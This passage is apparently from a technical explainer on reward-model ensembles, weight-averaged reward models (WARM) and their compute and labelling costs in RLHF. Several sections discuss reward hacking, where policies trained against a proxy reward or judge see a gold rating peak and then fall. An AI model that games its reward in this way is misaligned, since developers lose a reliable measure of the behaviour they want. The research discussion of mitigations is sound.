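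Merging ten models instead of six delayed the point at which reward hacking lowered the reward from a separate, larger model, but did not raise that reward's peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect the peak did not rise because the four extra models were less accurate. The larger model's reward still eventually fell, however many models were merged.

WARM also did better than an ensemble that averaged scores, but that ensemble had only two members because of the computing resources it needed. In a fairer comparison, WARM with two models still beat it. These results do not show whether merging six models is better than averaging their scores.

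Miao and colleagues included WARM among the methods they compared with EPPO, which penalises changes in energy loss. EPPO beat WARM by 45 points on helpfulness, 42 on harmlessness, 34 on general instructions and 20 on summaries. It beat the mean ensemble by more on all four, so WARM probably worked better than averaging scores here, and it takes a fraction of the compute to run. The ensemble minimum did better than WARM on helpfulness and general instructions. A single reward model with a KL penalty did better than WARM on harmlessness and slightly better on general instructions, and it required training only one reward model.

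The merged model gives one score per response, so the developer can no longer penalise disagreement between members or use it as a warning. Keeping the original members on disk would still let the developer check a sample of responses for rising disagreement. If five members rescored a random 1% of the policy's responses, they would add only 0.1N operations per token to the 14N in the basic example.

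### Use in production

Google DeepMind used an improved version of WARM to train Gemma 3, a family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from running code, and from maths problems with known answers. This shows that weight averaging is practical for a widely released model family, but not how much it contributed, since Gemma 3 also differed from its predecessor in architecture and other parts of its training.

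There is otherwise little published evidence of ensembles in production. Many developers now use several kinds of reward instead of several models trained for the same job. GLM-5, for example, combines rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models. These signals can correct one another's mistakes, but their disagreement is harder to interpret than an ensemble's because they may measure different things.

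Some developers avoid reward models. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in the reinforcement-learning data has an answer that a program can check. The developers chose such prompts so that noise from a learned reward could not dominate training. Where exact checks exist, they use less compute than an ensemble and remove the errors that an ensemble is meant to average out. An incomplete check can still reward the wrong behaviour.

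### An ensemble or one larger reward model

Five reward models with N parameters each need about the same memory and arithmetic as one model with 5N parameters. The ensemble gives more accurate scores only if averaging five models reduces the error variance more than making one model five times larger does. The earlier variance formula gives the break-even points.

| Correlation between members' errors | Error variance removed by averaging five members |
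|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 20% |

If the correlation between members' errors is 0.75, as it might be in a fine-tuning ensemble, a single model five times larger is a better choice than a five-member ensemble if it removes more than 20% of the error variance. The larger model may also correct some errors that all the smaller members share, which averaging cannot do.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that each member's size matters more when the members are very small. Five separately pretrained models with 220 million parameters each have 43% more parameters in total than one model with 770 million. Yet in best-of-n, the larger model's win rate was 7 points higher on summaries and about the same on dialogue. At the next size up, the five smaller models roughly matched the larger one, but a fine-tuning ensemble of the same size did worse on summaries.

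These comparisons used best-of-n, and an ensemble's measure of disagreement may be more useful in reinforcement learning. Ensembles and larger reward models can be combined, since Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped with their largest reward models. A better starting model may take less compute than either option, because it improves every member without increasing the compute needed to run it.

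A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared 4-billion-parameter judges that had been trained for judging with similar judges that had not. Among judges that reason before answering, the policy trained against the specially trained judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy trained against the judge without that training was rated 542.

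Special training raised the peak from 476 to 961 points for judges that answer immediately, and that advantage lasted throughout. These judges also take less compute to run because they don't write out their reasoning. In a separate experiment, the most accurate judge on a fixed test was not the best one to train a policy against. A developer choosing between one large model and an ensemble should therefore compare them by training policies against each, at least on a small scale.

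### An ensemble or more labels

More computation is often much cheaper than more human labels. In the earlier example, an 8-billion-parameter policy is trained on a million responses. Using five reward models instead of one adds about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, including those needed to train the four extra models. Suppose an accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour, and a human comparison costs $1. The ensemble then adds about 36 accelerator-hours, or roughly $110. The same money would buy 110 comparisons, a negligible addition to a dataset of 100,000.

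Ensembles cost more in larger projects. If the policy and the reward models each had 400 billion parameters, and the policy trained on 20 times as many responses, the ensemble would add about $70,000 to the cost, enough to pay for 70,000 more comparisons. These prices are only illustrative, but they show why an ensemble can be an easy choice for a small project and an expensive one for a large developer.

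Labels and ensembles also correct different errors. If every member learned the same accidental pattern from a shared sample, new comparisons can remove it but averaging cannot. However, more labels of the same kind bring diminishing returns, as the rule of Aouad and colleagues implies.

If the ensemble's members agree but independent checks show that it scores the policy's latest responses too high, the money is better spent on new comparisons that include those responses. If the members disagree and their mean is clearly more accurate than any one of them, the money is better spent on an ensemble, though a merged model may provide much of the same benefit at a lower running cost.
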